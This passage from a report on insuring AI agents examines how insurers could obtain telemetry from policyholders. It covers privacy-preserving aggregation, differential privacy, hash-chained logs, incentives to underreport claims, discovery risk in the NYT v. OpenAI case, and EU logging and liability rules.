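In Insurance Thought Leadership, Proeve argues for an independent organisation that would interpret technical evidence for underwriters, much as a credit rating agency assesses borrowers for lenders. Policyholders worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a coverage dispute, and insurers worry that they could be liable if they ignore a fault. An intermediary could inspect the travel company's traces, tell the company what to fix, and send the insurer a rating.

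NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is an encouraging precedent. Pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. Pilots have less to fear from reporting to NASA than to the regulator, because NASA doesn't license them. Trout and colleagues cite the system as evidence that a whole industry can pool incident data while preserving privacy.

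They want something similar for AI, where each record would give a short summary, the type of system and model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and the cause. They call anonymising such data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That claim is more plausible for the cause and the type of harm than for the forensic evidence they would also include, such as tool-call logs, redacted transcripts and reasoning traces. Removing the travel company's name from a record of a $900,000 refund lawsuit would not hide the company's identity from anyone who had read about the case.

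An intermediary with full access to the logs can investigate problems nobody expected, which a fixed set of metrics doesn't allow. But it also creates another central store that someone could attack. Its independence, like a licensed verifier's, depends on who pays it. The companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of those securities had top ratings before they failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The policy must also specify when the intermediary has to tell the insurer about a serious fault. The insurer can't react to a fault that only the company knows about, but sharing everything with the insurer would leave the company no better protected than before.

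### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, a paper by Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), proposed using it to measure risk across financial firms, which don't want to reveal their positions. AI insurers could use it to find out how much cover they have collectively sold to users of one model version.

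Suppose three insurers have exposures of $300 million, $200 million and $100 million. Each splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to the true amount, keeps one and sends one to each competitor. The table shows the pieces in millions of dollars.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | True exposure (secret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces from insurer A | 230 | 120 | −50 | 300 |
| Pieces from insurer B | 90 | −200 | 310 | 200 |
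| Pieces from insurer C | −40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Published column total | 280 | −20 | 340 | 600 |

Each insurer publishes only the total of the pieces it holds, and these totals add up to the combined exposure of $600 million. A single piece reveals nothing, because the real method draws the pieces at random from a very large range.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has tried a related method on real cyber losses using a system called SCRAM, which de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *SCRAM*. Each company encrypts its figures, and the system adds them up without decrypting them. Every company must then use its own secret key to help unlock the result, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. The first run found three types of security failure that had each caused more than $1 million in total losses. One was communication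 through network ports that should have been closed, even though every company said it blocked them.

The early system was cumbersome. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that participants typed in their data by hand on isolated computers, that the system could only count and add, and that one company had entered its data in the wrong format. Encryption makes such errors hard to fix because nobody can look at the individual entries.

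In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 American companies, collecting ratings for 22 security controls and the losses from incidents that cost more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023. The companies had a 6.4 percent yearly chance of an incident, with an average loss of $145,000, so the expected loss was $9,280 a year. The model's forecast for a company with much weaker security was $49,723.

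A yearly rate of 6.4 percent across 25 companies for two and a half years amounts to only four incidents. The results did not clearly show how many were large, so Reynolds and colleagues assumed that a quarter were, based on other sectors. Their estimate that 1 percent of incidents would cost more than $1 million comes from that assumption and the loss distributions they chose. If they had had access to the four records, they could have seen the actual losses. They also warn that the participants were probably more careful than average. SCRAM is therefore good evidence that competitors will contribute secret data to a joint calculation, but weak evidence about severe losses.

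Encryption also doesn't stop the result from revealing private information. In the example above, insurers A and B could share their figures, subtract their $500 million from the total and learn C's exposure. Magrefty, in *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, showed that SCRAM's totals could reveal sensitive information about individual companies. Suppose the totals for five travel companies are one incident and $900,000 in losses. All five then know the size of the loss, and the four that had no incident know that it happened to one of the others.

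### Blurring the answer

Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to a result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the calculation with noise. M meets the standard if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

The privacy parameter ε limits how much any one record can change the chances of a result. When ε is 1, including a record makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A common method for counts adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the count.

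Suppose 50 of the agent's sessions in June ended in an incident. One session can change that count by at most one, so with ε set to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, or 3 percent of the count. The insurer might receive 49 or 52, which is nearly as useful as the exact number.

That protects a single session, but one passenger may have many. To protect a passenger who could have up to 20 sessions, Δ must rise to 20, which raises the standard deviation to about 28, more than half the count. The noise is much smaller relative to the total in a large pool. If 1,000 companies had 50,000 incidents between them, hiding everything about a company with up to 500 incidents would take noise with a standard deviation of about 707, or 1.4 percent of the total.

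Repeated reports need more noise as well. If the travel company publishes a running total every month, a session in January affects all twelve reports. The simplest way to keep the overall ε at 1 is to use an ε of one twelfth for each report, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 17. The company could reduce the standard deviation in the yearly total to about 4.9 by adding noise once to each month's count and then summing the noisy counts.

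The noise distorts counts of rare events more than counts of common ones. If an agent had no catastrophic failures, the reported count, rounded to a whole number, would still be one or more about 30% of the time. If it had one failure, the report would show none about as often. The noise distorts dollar totals even more. When one incident can cost up to $1 million, the noise has a standard deviation of $1.4 million, which would hide the $900,000 lawsuit.

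The same problem affects small groups, such as the 25 companies with four incidents, where noise of 1.4 would be 35 percent of the count. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two alternatives. The first turns each number into yes-or-no questions and randomises some of the answers. The second puts similar values into groups and reports only a summary of each group. Both lose some accuracy, which does the most harm when an insurer has only a few severe losses to learn from.

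### What remains for a disputed claim

| Method | Who can still see or infer private data | A rare, severe failure | A disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics computed by the company | The company | Missed unless an agreed metric captures it | No help |
| Secure enclave | Anyone who breaks the chip's protection | Missed unless the program looks for it | Little help, unless the program can release a chosen trace |
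| Independent intermediary | The intermediary and anyone who breaches it | A reviewer may find it in the full text | Useful if the intermediary keeps the traces |
| Multi-party computation | Participants who combine what they know | Lost in a large total, or easy to identify in a small one | No help |
| Differential privacy | Whoever holds the data before adding noise | Hidden by the noise | No help |

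A total can't show whether the agent promised a refund to a particular passenger, so the claims adjuster still needs that passenger's trace. The travel company can keep the trace on its own servers until the passenger sues. The company can remove other people's names before handing it over, but it can't redact the promise or the facts the passenger relied on.

The insurer may worry that the company will edit a damaging conversation before handing it over. To address this, the company could send the insurer a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation every day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different code. The company should add a random value to each file before calculating the code and keep that value secret until a claim, so that nobody can test guesses about a short message. When the company hands over a disputed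 conversation, the insurer recalculates the code and compares it with the original. This would expose any edit made after the company sent the fingerprint, but a conversation that the company never logged would have no fingerprint to check.

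## Incentives to record less and report less

A company that sends its insurer fingerprints of its logs still decides what to log and which problems to report. Sometimes its cheapest choice is to log little or report nothing. The table lists four things the travel company might do.

| Act | At the travel company | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting a claim | It pays angry passengers itself and doesn't tell the insurer | Unusual payments in the tool-call log |
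| Not reporting a near miss, an error that could have caused a loss but didn't | An employee stops the agent from refunding a whole flight by mistake | Records of human overrides |
| Not recording an event | It turns off text logging | A count of requests from the model provider |
| Altering the record | Someone deletes a false promise from a trace | A fingerprint that the insurer already holds |

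Telemetry makes it harder for an insured company to hide a claim or a near miss. It can also give the company a reason to log less, because anything it logs might raise its premium or help someone sue it.

### When a claim costs more than it pays

Suppose a hotel group has AI cover with a $25,000 deductible. Its booking agent sells some rooms twice, and the group owes the stranded guests $60,000. If it claims, the insurer pays $35,000 but raises the premium by $15,000 a year for three years. Claiming brings in $35,000 and costs $45,000, so the group pays the guests itself and doesn't report the loss. It would gain by claiming only if the loss were above $70,000, the deductible plus the extra premiums.

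Now suppose the insurer has a data feed and would raise the premium by the same $45,000 if it discovered the incident itself. Claiming costs the group $70,000 in total. Silence costs $60,000 plus $45,000 × q, where q is the chance that the insurer finds out, so silence is cheaper only if q is below 22 percent. A feed that showed 300 compensation payments in one weekend would probably raise q well above that, but a feed of settings and model versions would not.

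A Chinese car insurance reform shows how strongly customers respond when claims raise their premiums. From 2015, the insurance regulator increased the penalty for past claims, region by region. The surcharge for a driver with one claim in the previous year, compared with a driver with none, rose from 10 percent to 15 percent. Li and Zheng (2024), in *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, used more than seven million policies to compare regions that had made the change with regions that had not. Liability claims fell by 28 percent and claims for damage to the driver's own car fell by 52 percent, with small claims falling the most.

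If safer driving cut both kinds of claim equally, by 28 percent, it explains slightly more than half of the fall in own-car claims. The other 46 percent of the fall was damage that drivers paid for themselves. Some of the fall in liability claims could also come from unreported accidents, since two drivers can settle in cash. But claims on China's compulsory liability policies fell too, and the reform had not changed the penalty for those. So the reform probably made drivers safer and the claims record less complete.

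In a Canadian poll of 1,000 people, described in Recamara's *To report or not to report*, about a quarter of those who had had a collision in the past five years said they paid for the repairs themselves to avoid a higher premium. In all, 43 percent paid for the repairs themselves, and 57 percent of these did so for that reason. Many Canadian drivers don't know that they must tell their insurer about a collision even if they don't claim, and that an insurer that finds out later may be able to void the policy.

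The hotel group's loss falls between these two kinds of car claim. The group can't hide the problem as easily as a driver can hide a dented bumper, because guests who lost their rooms can complain to a court or a newspaper. But it can pay most of them before they complain.

### Silence that nobody planned

Workers' compensation insurance pays employees who get hurt at work, and many employers pay more for it after a claim, so researchers have studied whether employers discourage claims. *Claim Suppression Review* (2022) describes a study for British Columbia's public insurer that surveyed 150 employers and 699 workers injured between 2017 and 2019. About half of the workers whose injury kept them off work never reported it to the insurer, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021). Only 4 to 13 percent of injured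 workers had faced employer pressure or inducements not to claim.

Most failures to claim had more ordinary causes. The Institute for Work & Health's *Nature and extent of claim suppression in B.C.'s workers' compensation system* (2021) found that 40 percent of the workers who didn't claim didn't know their rights or how to apply, and 36 percent thought a claim wasn't worth their time. Estimates of how much goes unclaimed vary widely. An earlier briefing from the institute put the consensus for Canada at about 20 percent of injuries that seemed to qualify.

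The same thing could happen with AI agents. An employee who corrects the travel company's agent may not know that an insurer wants to hear about it, and a passenger who lost $15 may not bother to complain. Automatic records are well suited to cases like these, where nobody is hiding anything, because they don't depend on anyone remembering to report.

If two organisations record the same kind of event, researchers can also estimate how many events both missed. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared a register of 70,063 injuries with another of 44,075, and found 31,189 injuries in both. The larger register therefore contained about 71 percent of the injuries in the smaller one. If it also contained 71 percent of all injuries, the true total was about 99,000, of which roughly 16,000 were in neither register. After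 adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth, the study estimated that 13,522 were missing from both. Underreporting was 50 percent higher among workers in insecure jobs.

An AI insurer could estimate the total number of incidents by comparing the travel company's incident list with passengers' complaints to their card companies. If the company listed 40 incidents, the card companies received complaints about 30, and 20 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about ten are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. If neither staff nor passengers noticed some polite false promises, that assumption would fail and the estimate would be too low.

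Third-party reports sometimes reveal injuries that workers and employers didn't report. According to the advocacy site Injured Workers Online, researchers found that many clinicians' injury reports in Ontario had no matching report from the worker or the employer. The insurer knew about those injuries but never turned the reports into claims.

### When keeping no log is cheaper

Suppose keeping full traces would save the hotel group $10,000 a year in premiums and an average of $5,000 a year in legal defence costs, while storage would cost $3,000 a year. Suppose the traces would also add a 2 percent chance each year that someone suing the group finds evidence worth $1 million in damages. That risk would cost an average of $20,000 a year, so the group would lose $8,000 a year by keeping the traces, and it keeps none. Keeping them would save money only if the added chance were below 1.2 percent.

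The $1 million goes to people whom the agent harmed and who could not have proved it without the traces. If the court awards the right amount and the premium cut reflects a real saving, the traces are worth a combined $12,000 a year to everyone involved.

The calculation also assumes that the group pays the damages and its own lawyers. If the policy covers both, the group pays only its deductible, an average of $500 a year, and comes out $6,500 ahead by logging. The insurer saves the $5,000 in defence costs but pays another $19,500 a year in expected damages, even before it gives a discount. The insurer may then prefer that the group log less. Schwarcz and Wolff make this point about cyber insurers, which may avoid collecting details of an incident because plaintiffs could obtain them and build a stronger case.

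Requiring telemetry can strengthen a company's incentive to record and report less. The insurer's copy gives plaintiffs another source of evidence, and a company that knows its insurer reads the log has more reason to control what its software writes there.

### Breach investigations without a report

Companies already limit what they record and report after cyberattacks because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can compel each side to hand over relevant records. In American law, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice from discovery, and work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit. After a breach, companies therefore often have an outside lawyer hire and supervise the technical investigators, hoping to keep the findings private.

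For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to insist that no report be written. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped word it, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs".

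Many of the lawyers blamed court decisions from 2020, including one that made the bank Capital One hand over its breach report. One lawyer commissioned written reports in about 75 percent of cases before that decision and in at most 25 percent afterwards.

Interviews can't establish how common these practices are across the industry, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, and people who volunteer to talk may not be typical. But lawyers had little reason to exaggerate a habit that makes their own profession look bad. The interviews also suggest that written reports are a biased sample, because some lawyers were more willing to commission one when the client's security had been good than when it had been terrible. An insurer that relied only on written reports would see too few of the worst failures.

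Lawyers also often refused to give insurers anything in writing because they feared losing privilege. That fear may be weaker for liability insurance, because American courts generally let a policyholder share privileged material about its defence with the liability insurer paying for that defence without losing privilege. No court had directly decided whether the same applies to a cyber insurer after a breach.

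Legal privilege usually doesn't protect an agent's traces the way it can protect an investigator's report, because software creates the traces during ordinary business, before anyone thinks of a lawsuit. Sending them to a lawyer afterwards doesn't change that. A company that wants no damaging traces has to avoid creating them or delete them early.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI shows how far discovery can reach. The publishers wanted logs of ChatGPT's replies to see how it used their articles. In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep every log, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to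 preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted from then on, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The court ended that duty for most new chats in September 2025.

It also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that OpenAI first removed identifying details, that a strict confidentiality order applies, and that the sample excludes deleted, temporary and enterprise chats. OpenAI had offered to search for and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the full sample in January 2026, finding that Wang had given users' privacy enough weight, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more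 logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

None of those users was a party to the case, and few of their conversations are likely to have involved newspapers. If a guest tells the hotel group's agent about an illness, that message could likewise become evidence in someone else's lawsuit.

The travel company is unlikely to face a demand on this scale. American courts weigh the burden of producing records against what is at stake, and a judge in a $900,000 refund case might allow a request for a few hundred conversations. Even a few hundred could be enough to hurt the company's defence. If a traveller sues over an unsafe meal and the logs contain 14 earlier wrong answers about allergies, the traveller's lawyer will argue that the company should have noticed.

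The case also shows that deleting records carries legal risk. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they called "discovery misconduct". They allege that it deleted conversations and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its data for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers want OpenAI to pay their legal fees for pursuing the evidence, and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

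In American federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they would have hurt the company's case. The rule doesn't punish a company for never having made a record, and routinely deleting logs after 30 days is generally lawful until a lawsuit is in prospect. A company is therefore safest deleting logs before anyone has complained, which is when an insurer would most like to see them.

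### How telemetry can cost a company its cover

Logs can also help an insurer avoid paying its own customer. Suppose the travel company states in its January application that an employee approves every refund over $100, but the settings log shows that this rule was already switched off at weekends. The insurer could seek to rescind the policy, as Travelers did over a statement about multi-factor authentication. The dated log would serve as proof, so the insurer would not need to reconstruct the settings after a loss.

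The insurer could also refuse a single claim. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in logging, poor responses to alerts and "known issues" visible in the telemetry. If the policy makes complete logs a condition of cover, a week of missing data may be a breach. If an alert about false promises appeared in December and the policy began in January, the insurer can argue that the company knew of the problem and did not disclose it. The company may not have read the alert, but that will be hard to prove.

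The consequences of an honest mistake depend on the law. In many American states, an insurer can rescind a policy over an innocent misstatement if it was important enough. Under British law, which is more lenient, an insurer that would have charged a careless customer $8,000 instead of $6,000 had it known the truth still pays 75 percent of the claim. A British insurer also can't rely on the breach of a safety condition if the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely, so the higher refund limit would probably not defeat a claim about false fare promises.

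Telemetry can also help the customer. An insurer that received the settings feed for six months, saw that the approval rule was off and kept taking premiums may have given up its right to object. Customers therefore have a reason to share data before a loss, but insurers have a reason not to look at it. The policy should specify what the insurer must do with the data it receives. A fair policy might let the insurer rescind coverage based on telemetry only if the customer lied deliberately, and require it to raise any other problem within, say, 30 days or lose the right to rely on it. Such a clause would benefit companies that give misleading answers without quite lying, and other customers would pay slightly higher premiums.

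### What aviation protects

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew on the same approach had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The disaster led to the reporting system that NASA has run since 1976.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots a reason to file reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported the violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided it was accidental and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA still records the violation.

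Many airlines also run flight-data programmes, which are closer to telemetry. Software checks each flight's recorder data and flags events such as an approach that was too fast. A small team, often including a member of the pilots' union, can contact the crew to ask why it happened, while managers see totals. The FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The fast approach is recorded even if the crew would rather not report it, and the crew can then explain the reason, which is not in the data.

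The travel company could copy much of this. Its software could flag an unusual refund, and a reviewer with no say over anyone's pay could ask the employee what happened. The legal protection is harder to copy. Pilots were afraid of the FAA, and the FAA could itself promise leniency. A company that runs AI agents fears its insurer, its customers and the courts, and none of them can make promises for the others. Even in aviation, courts disagreed about whether to protect crew reports made to airlines' own safety programmes. A federal court in Florida gave them limited protection in 1997 after a crash near Cali in Colombia, while one in Kentucky declined in 2008 after a crash in Lexington. Unlike a hotel group's finance manager, pilots also have a personal reason to want hazards fixed, because they are aboard the aircraft.

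Trout and colleagues would make reporting to a NASA-style database of AI incidents voluntary, but require companies to disclose severe incidents. This distinction makes sense because a company with nothing to gain from reporting a $10 million failure won't volunteer it, even anonymously.

### Limits on use and penalties for gaps

An insurer could promise not to raise the premium after an incident that the customer reports promptly. The hotel group would then collect its $35,000 and have no reason to hide the double bookings. But the Chinese drivers appear to have become safer because claims cost them more, so a full amnesty would weaken that incentive. It would be better to exempt near misses and keep the surcharge for losses. Customers may then describe small losses as near misses, so the policy needs to define a near miss as an incident in which nobody outside the company lost money.

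An insurance policy can't stop a plaintiff from obtaining the records, because the plaintiff never signed it. Only a legislature or a court can. Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law keep an investigation's findings confidential, whether or not a lawyer supervised it, while requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. Applied to AI agents, this would let the hotel group investigate why its agent sold rooms twice without giving the plaintiffs its findings. Most of the 2 percent risk would remain, because the plaintiffs could still get the traces. Shielding the traces as well would remove the risk, but only by denying injured guests evidence they need, which the benefit doesn't justify.

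To get the missing analysis, insurers could also encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, as Trout and colleagues suggest. A company with $1 million at stake would probably agree, though its lawyer would try to delay the report until the guests' lawsuits were over.

The expected penalty for missing logs must exceed the $8,000 a year that the hotel group saves by keeping none. If the insurer checks for logs only after a claim, and the group has a 1 percent chance of a claim each year, the penalty must exceed $800,000, which amounts to refusing most large claims. That would also hurt the guests if the group couldn't pay them itself. If a reviewer asks for the log of one randomly chosen day each quarter, the insurer will almost certainly discover within the year that the group keeps no logs, and a $10,000 surcharge is enough. The policy should forgive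 short gaps that the company reports, since honest companies also have server failures.

### Logs that expose an edit

The short codes that serve as fingerprints are called hashes. In a hash chain, the software calculates the code for each new entry from that entry and the previous code together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, xₙ)

Here xₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous code, and H is the function that calculates the code. Each code therefore depends on every entry before it.

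In a toy version, the code starts at 1. Each new code is the remainder when 7 times the previous code, plus the refund in dollars, is divided by 997.

| Refund | Code in the original log | Code after someone changes $120 to $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $850 | 857 | 857 |
| $120 | 137 | 37 |
| $900 | 862 | 162 |
| $60 | 112 | 197 |

The edit changes the code for that refund and every code after it. Deleting an entry or swapping two would normally change the codes too. If the company had sent its insurer only the last code, 112, the insurer could recalculate the chain after a claim, get 197 and know that someone had changed the log. A company that sends one code a day therefore lets its insurer check later whether the records of thousands of conversations were changed, and the code itself reveals nothing about those conversations.

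With this toy function, a forger could change another refund to bring the last code back to 112. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that. But if the company never sends a code to anyone else, it can edit an entry and recalculate the whole chain, and the log will show no sign of the change. If it does send codes, an entry can be changed undetected only until the next one goes out, so with daily codes an employee has until the end of the day.

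A chain of codes linking log entries can't show whether an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. If the company sets its software to skip conversations in which a customer mentions a lawyer, the codes will still link correctly. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omissions, because the software doesn't number the conversations it skips.

### Checking the log against the provider's count

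To catch an omission, the insurer needs a count that the company doesn't control, such as the model provider's count of requests. Suppose the travel company's June log contains 198,000 requests to the model, while the provider billed it for 205,000. The missing 7,000 may be tests or failed requests that the software sent again, but the company should be able to explain them. The provider needs to share only its total.

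The check works only for activity that passes through the provider. It won't show that an employee phoned a passenger and offered $500 to drop a complaint, or that the agent paid a refund twice after a single request. A company could also send its riskiest work to a second provider or run a downloadable model itself, and the first provider's count would still match. Providers may be happy to supply a count but much less willing to supply the detailed records that explain it, because those might show that their model caused the loss.

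The insurer can also compare the refund agent's log with records from the company's bank or payment processor. If those records show 5,000 refunds in June and the log contains 4,940, the insurer knows that 60 are missing from the log and can ask for those entries by date and amount.

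## Whether contract or law should impose the requirement

An insurer can ask for the 60 missing refunds only if the travel company's policy gives it that right, and a company that dislikes such a clause can buy from an insurer that leaves it out. A law could prevent that, but it would also bind companies that no insurer was worried about.

### Four ways to arrange it

Suppose keeping full traces costs the travel company $3,000 a year, and giving its insurer access to them costs another $1,200 in engineering time and lost privacy. The insurer offers a 25 percent discount on a $6,000 premium, which saves the company $1,500.

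If insurers set their own terms, as they do now, the company refuses telemetry access because it would cost $4,200 and earn a discount of only $1,500. An insurer that makes access compulsory loses the customer to a rival with a shorter application form. The company can also go without AI cover or hope that an older policy pays. Small firms avoid most of the paperwork because insurers with short forms will usually take them.

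Second, the law could make the company buy insurance without requiring logs. Massachusetts began requiring drivers to have insurance in 1927, and CSIS notes that every state except New Hampshire eventually followed. But monitoring stayed voluntary, and only about 3 percent of drivers took part in the market that Jin and Vasserman studied. A company that just needs proof of insurance will look for the cheapest policy, so this could help the laxest insurers most. A small firm that every insurer turned down would have to switch off its agent.

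Compulsory insurance can also take away the insurer's main sanction, which is refusing to pay. To get victims paid, the law often makes a car insurer compensate an injured person even when the driver broke a condition of the policy, and lets the insurer try to recover the money from the driver. If AI cover worked the same way, the insurer would have to pay a traveller who ate an unsafe meal even if the travel company had deleted its logs. That is fair to the traveller, but the insurer would then have to enforce a logging clause with surcharges or cancellation.

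Now suppose the law makes the company keep logs and lets insurers ask for access. The company spends the $3,000 whatever it does about insurance. Sharing the logs costs another $1,200 and earns $1,500, so it agrees. The strict insurer no longer loses customers over the cost of keeping logs, because its rivals' customers have to keep them too. The company can still refuse access, and a public authority has to check that the logs exist. The burden is heaviest for small firms, since $3,000 is 0.015 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million but 1 percent for a guesthouse that takes in $300,000. Lawmakers could exempt low-risk uses, or put the duty on software suppliers, which can build logging once for all their customers.

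Under the last arrangement, companies report incidents to a public body, which removes the names and shares the data with every insurer. Small insurers gain the most, since they have few claims of their own to learn from. But an insurer could learn only what refund agents cost on average, not whether this travel company reviews its refunds, so the company would have no new reason to be careful.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Small firms | Can a firm escape? |
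|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers set terms | Policyholders, and insurers that review the data | Can usually find a short form, with little help to prevent losses | Yes, by going uninsured or choosing a laxer insurer |
| Law compels insurance only | Every firm covered by the law, through premiums | May have to stop using AI if no insurer accepts them | Not legally by going uninsured, but a laxer insurer will do |
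| Law compels logging | Every firm covered by the law, or its software supplier | Face a high cost relative to revenue unless exempt | Not from keeping logs, though it can refuse to share them |
| Reports to a public body | Taxpayers, and firms that have incidents | Pay little unless something goes wrong | Only by staying silent |

A legislature can combine these. California's law on self-driving cars requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and requires cars that the public uses to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data requirement works because a crash is a clear signal to save the data. When a chatbot makes a false promise about a fare, the company may not learn for a month that the conversation mattered.

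### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a general logging law. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act's "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, which may be a software firm rather than the company behind the underlying model.

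- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how it runs.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. They must also monitor the system and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.
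- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to CSIS, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

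Browne Jacobson expects Article 72 to make continuous observation of AI systems seem normal, though the firm warns that nobody yet knows exactly how regulators will apply it. The Act gives insurers less direct help, because an insurer, unlike a regulator, has to negotiate for the logs. A deployer can also comply with the Act by keeping a log for only six months, and would then lack that evidence if a lawsuit arrived in the eighth. Outside remote biometric identification, the Act doesn't list what each log entry must contain, so a compliant log might leave out the text of conversations. The travel company's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so none of these duties would apply to it.

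### How liability rules change what a log is worth

Whether a log helps the company that keeps it depends partly on what a court has to decide. Under negligence, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while the company's care doesn't matter under strict liability.

Suppose an agent's bad advice causes $100,000 of harm, and nobody disputes that the agent gave it. A court would wrongly find a careful company negligent 40 percent of the time if the company had no records, but only 10 percent of the time if it could produce records of its tests and reviews. It would find a careless company negligent 60 percent of the time without records and 95 percent of the time with them. The table shows what each company can expect to pay in these cases, and under a rule that the court presumes negligence if the records are missing.

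| Rule | Careful, no records | Careful, full records | Careless, no records | Careless, full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $40,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $95,000 |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Negligence, presumed if records are missing | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Under ordinary negligence, keeping records saves a careful company $30,000 and costs a careless one $35,000, so the companies whose records an insurer most needs have the strongest reason not to keep any. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, from case studies in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation, that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. The figures in the first row are consistent with that claim, but they show a saving only for the careful company.

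Strict liability removes the careless company's reason to avoid recording its own carelessness and the careful company's reason to keep proof of care for court. Both would still want a record of what the agent did, in case a traveller blames it for advice it never gave. They would also have more reason to use their logs to prevent accidents, because they would pay for every one. The presumption gives companies the strongest reason to keep records, because even the careless company saves $5,000 by having logs.

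The choice of liability rule also affects what insurers can learn from claims. In Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, a lawyer asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Under negligence law, when a careful company's agent hurts someone, the victim bears the loss and the insurer has no claim to pay. An insurer that priced cover from past claims would therefore underestimate how often agents do harm, although it might still estimate its own costs correctly.

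### The European presumption

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive contains a similar presumption. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defect, but the injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them.

Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court can presume what the claimant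 has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a firm that never recorded its agent's conversations can't disclose them. The presumption about safety rules fills part of this gap, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks logging required by law. But the AI Act won't require that logging for most high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and it may never require it for a refund agent.

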